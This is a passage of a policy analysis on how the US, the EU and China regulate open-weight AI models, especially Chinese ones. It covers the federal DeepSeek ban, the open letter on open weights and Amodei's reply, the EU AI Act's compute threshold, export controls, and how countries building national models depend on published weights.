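| Ban on DeepSeek in US federal civilian agencies' IT systems | Ordered by the Department of Homeland Security, October 2026 |
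| No Adversarial AI Act | Bill, not yet law |
| House committees' 12 recommendations | No legal force |
| EU duties for open models with systemic risk | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| China's duty to register exports of listed technology | In force since 16 October 2026 |
| China's proposed limits on exporting AI models | Draft; comments closed on 15 November |

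### American restrictions and the House recommendations

Federal agencies face the clearest restrictions. The Department of Homeland Security's order bans DeepSeek technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), welcomed the order in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) and promoted his own broader bill, the No Adversarial AI Act. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the bill would stop agencies from buying or using models from any company with ties to the CCP or another foreign adversary without first getting approval from Congress and the Office of Management and Budget.

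Private companies remain free to use Chinese models. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what American companies may send to particular foreign organisations, but it does not stop Americans from downloading a model. Z.AI is on the list, and anyone in the United States can still run GLM-5.3. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that Washington had not listed any Chinese developer over alleged distillation. This may have changed, because less than a week later China's commerce ministry protested against US sanctions on Chinese AI companies (*China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, Beijing Review, 2026).

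According to Bot Mutiny, the House chairmen propose broader measures in their report of 20 November. They want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, from work on federal contracts and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for the federal ban. They also want a national effort to build American open-weight models, systematic evaluation of Chinese ones, a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product.

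The chairmen base their case on Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap equipment spread through rural American phone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because replacing a model doesn't require physically removing equipment. DoorDash expected to move most of its uses to other models almost immediately. But the chairmen are right that a model that someone has renamed and built into another product is harder to find than network equipment.

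This makes the origin standard and the bill of materials the best-supported recommendations. They would help an agency or company discover an inherited slant or a known security flaw, whichever country the model came from. A ban based on nationality is less precise. It would exclude a Chinese model that criticises Beijing but admit a South Korean one that favours it, and Ozerov's audit found examples of both. It would also admit a backdoored version of an American model. A ban makes more sense for a power station or a military contractor, where a single hidden backdoor could be disastrous and tests cannot rule one out.

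A capable American open-weight model would reduce dependence on China. Bot Mutiny reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models. But anyone could remove the refusals from a capable American model too, so releasing one would not reduce misuse and could increase it.

### The open letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering stopping American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The release of Kimi K3 had alarmed Silicon Valley because the model came close to the best American ones. On 24 July, technology companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which is on Microsoft's website. More than 270 organisations eventually signed it.

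Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let a start-up, hospital or university use advanced AI without training a model from scratch or paying for the most expensive model on every task. Customers can also keep control of their data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid being locked into one supplier.

The signatories also argue that closed models pose security risks because they can be breached or misused, or can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If society relies on a handful of such models, each becomes a single point of failure. With open weights, many researchers can look for flaws, and defenders can have models as capable as the attackers'. The signatories admit that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse, but do not think this justifies a ban. They ask policymakers to avoid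 "premature restrictions", to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms".

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. This could happen with or without open weights, since the most dangerous model might be trained in secret for the Chinese army.

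Amodei's second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. Amodei thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones in these respects, because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". But a ban on use by American businesses would not help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry out such attacks.

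Amodei wants tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate because biological weapons threaten it too.

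The two sides therefore agree that the government should not ban open weights as a category, but disagree about what it should assume before there is enough evidence. The signatories expect openness to help defenders. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers, especially in biology, where a model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon but a defence would take years to develop. Amodei has the better argument for the most capable models, because a government that waits for demonstrated harm can still correct a closed model but cannot recall an open one. The argument is weaker for ordinary models, where mandatory testing would cost developers money and prevent little harm.

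The signatories are also right about concentration, which is a separate risk. The June access order supports the worry that a provider or government could cut off customers, and that worry is a good reason to want open weights, but it does not show that publishing the strongest hacking model is safe.

Both sides stand to gain from the policies they favour. Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models, and Microsoft earns money from hosting both open and closed ones, according to the website The State of AI. Signatories DoorDash and Uber use Chinese open-weight models. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI also signed, although they mostly sell closed models. That makes their support somewhat more persuasive, but both also publish open-weight models and would benefit from looser rules.

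Anthropic sells closed models that compete with cheap open-weight ones. Amodei concedes that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but says this has never been the goal. Limits on chips and distillation would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only it can easily follow. Exempting less capable models partly answers this charge, but much depends on where the government sets the capability threshold and who tests the models.

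*Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, published by the Washington research institute Brookings (2026), argues that American rules penalising open weights would favour closed models at home and let other countries lead in open ones. Applying the rules equally to foreign models would avoid part of this problem, but the United States would struggle to enforce them against a developer in Beijing.

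### The EU's duties for open models

The European Union already requires tests of the most powerful models. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

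The EU AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from preparing the technical documentation it requires for closed models, unless the model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk. Exempt developers still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training data. The rules apply to any developer that offers a model in the EU, including Chinese developers.

Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on how much computing its training took, which a common approximation gives as:

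training operations ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × training tokens

Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. A model that uses 40 billion weights per token and learns from 30 trillion tokens needs about 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so it falls just below the threshold even if it has 700 billion weights in total. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach, but until it does, the developer would not have to treat it as one.

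The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, but if the model's weights are open, this would only stop further official distribution. The duties to test and reduce risks therefore help most before publication.

The travel company would not normally take on these duties by fine-tuning Qwen. Under European Commission guidance from 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible as a developer only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing used to train the original.

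### Export controls

Export controls are a poor way to contain weights that are already public, because anyone abroad can copy them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A government can restrict the chips that developers need for training, or require developers to get a licence before they publish weights.

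The United States has concentrated on restricting chip exports. A January 2025 rule would also have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, though it exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply.

Amodei argues that, without American hardware, China cannot build more powerful models than the United States because it makes too few advanced chips. Chip controls may therefore delay the next Chinese model and give defenders more time to prepare. But they have not prevented strong open-weight releases. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead but that Chinese companies are finding ways around the restrictions. The controls also do not affect a hacker who runs GLM-5.3 on rented computers in another country.

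China is considering controls that would apply when a model is published. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), companies would need a licence to export a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, one with at least two trillion weights, or one that ranks among the world's top ten on public evaluations. The ministries would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data", a legal category for information vital to national security. The draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

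Models that are already public would be exempt, as would access through APIs, apps and websites. New open-weight releases would not be exempt, but the commerce ministry lists them among the cases that could get automatic licences. The Chinese government does not appear to have published a final version since the comment period ended.

Companies already have to register before exporting any listed technology, a duty that took effect on the day of the proposal. DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to a state-affiliated account quoted in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Registration gives the government advance notice of a release, but it is not a licence.

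If the draft becomes law in this form, a Chinese company may find it easier to offer its best model through an API than to publish the weights. Foreign customers would then lose the main protections of open weights. The change would reduce misuse by people the company could identify and block, but it would give the company, and potentially the Chinese state, more influence over everyone else.

### Why China has allowed open releases

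Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. That it hasn't suggests it considers the benefits worth the risk. Webster lists several benefits. Open releases showed that China was not as far behind as many people thought, put Chinese technology into products around the world, and may bring customers to Chinese cloud services. They also help start-ups attract money and staff, and let companies with too few chips reach users they could not serve themselves.

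Webster thinks a crackdown is unlikely to come from open models helping dissidents organise against the Communist Party, as some observers expect, because the authorities already monitor the platforms dissidents would have to use to reach the public. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem to Webster a more plausible trigger.

In a speech on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source while keeping AI secure and controllable. Nine days earlier, Reuters had revealed talks between China's commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). One option was to bar public release altogether. The October draft is milder, but it would give Beijing a legal means of stopping a particular release.

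### Countries that depend on open models

A Chinese restriction would also affect governments that use open weights to build their own national models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of these projects are developing language models, and 40 of the 50 disclose their approach. Nineteen build on an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and four do both. So 23 of the 40 rely at least partly on weights that someone else published, though not all of those weights are Chinese.

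The CNAS commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026) discusses what the draft controls mean for such countries' AI sovereignty (their ability to run AI on their own terms). It treats the draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long support for open-weight models.

Others worry about dependence even if the releases continue. A commentary in Lawfare compares Chinese open weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment that China once sold to developing countries. Ethiopia could no longer do without its phone network, and it needed years and a rival Chinese supplier to regain bargaining power over it. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, warns that Europe would exchange one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically.

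A country depends less on the supplier of an open-weight model than on a supplier of telecoms equipment or a closed API, because it can keep using and adapting the model it has. To limit the remaining dependence, a government can store verified copies of several models from different countries, keep its own training data in a form that works with any of them, and pay for enough computing and expertise to continue developing them. These measures would give the government time to find another supplier, though they would not replace a steady supply of new models from abroad.
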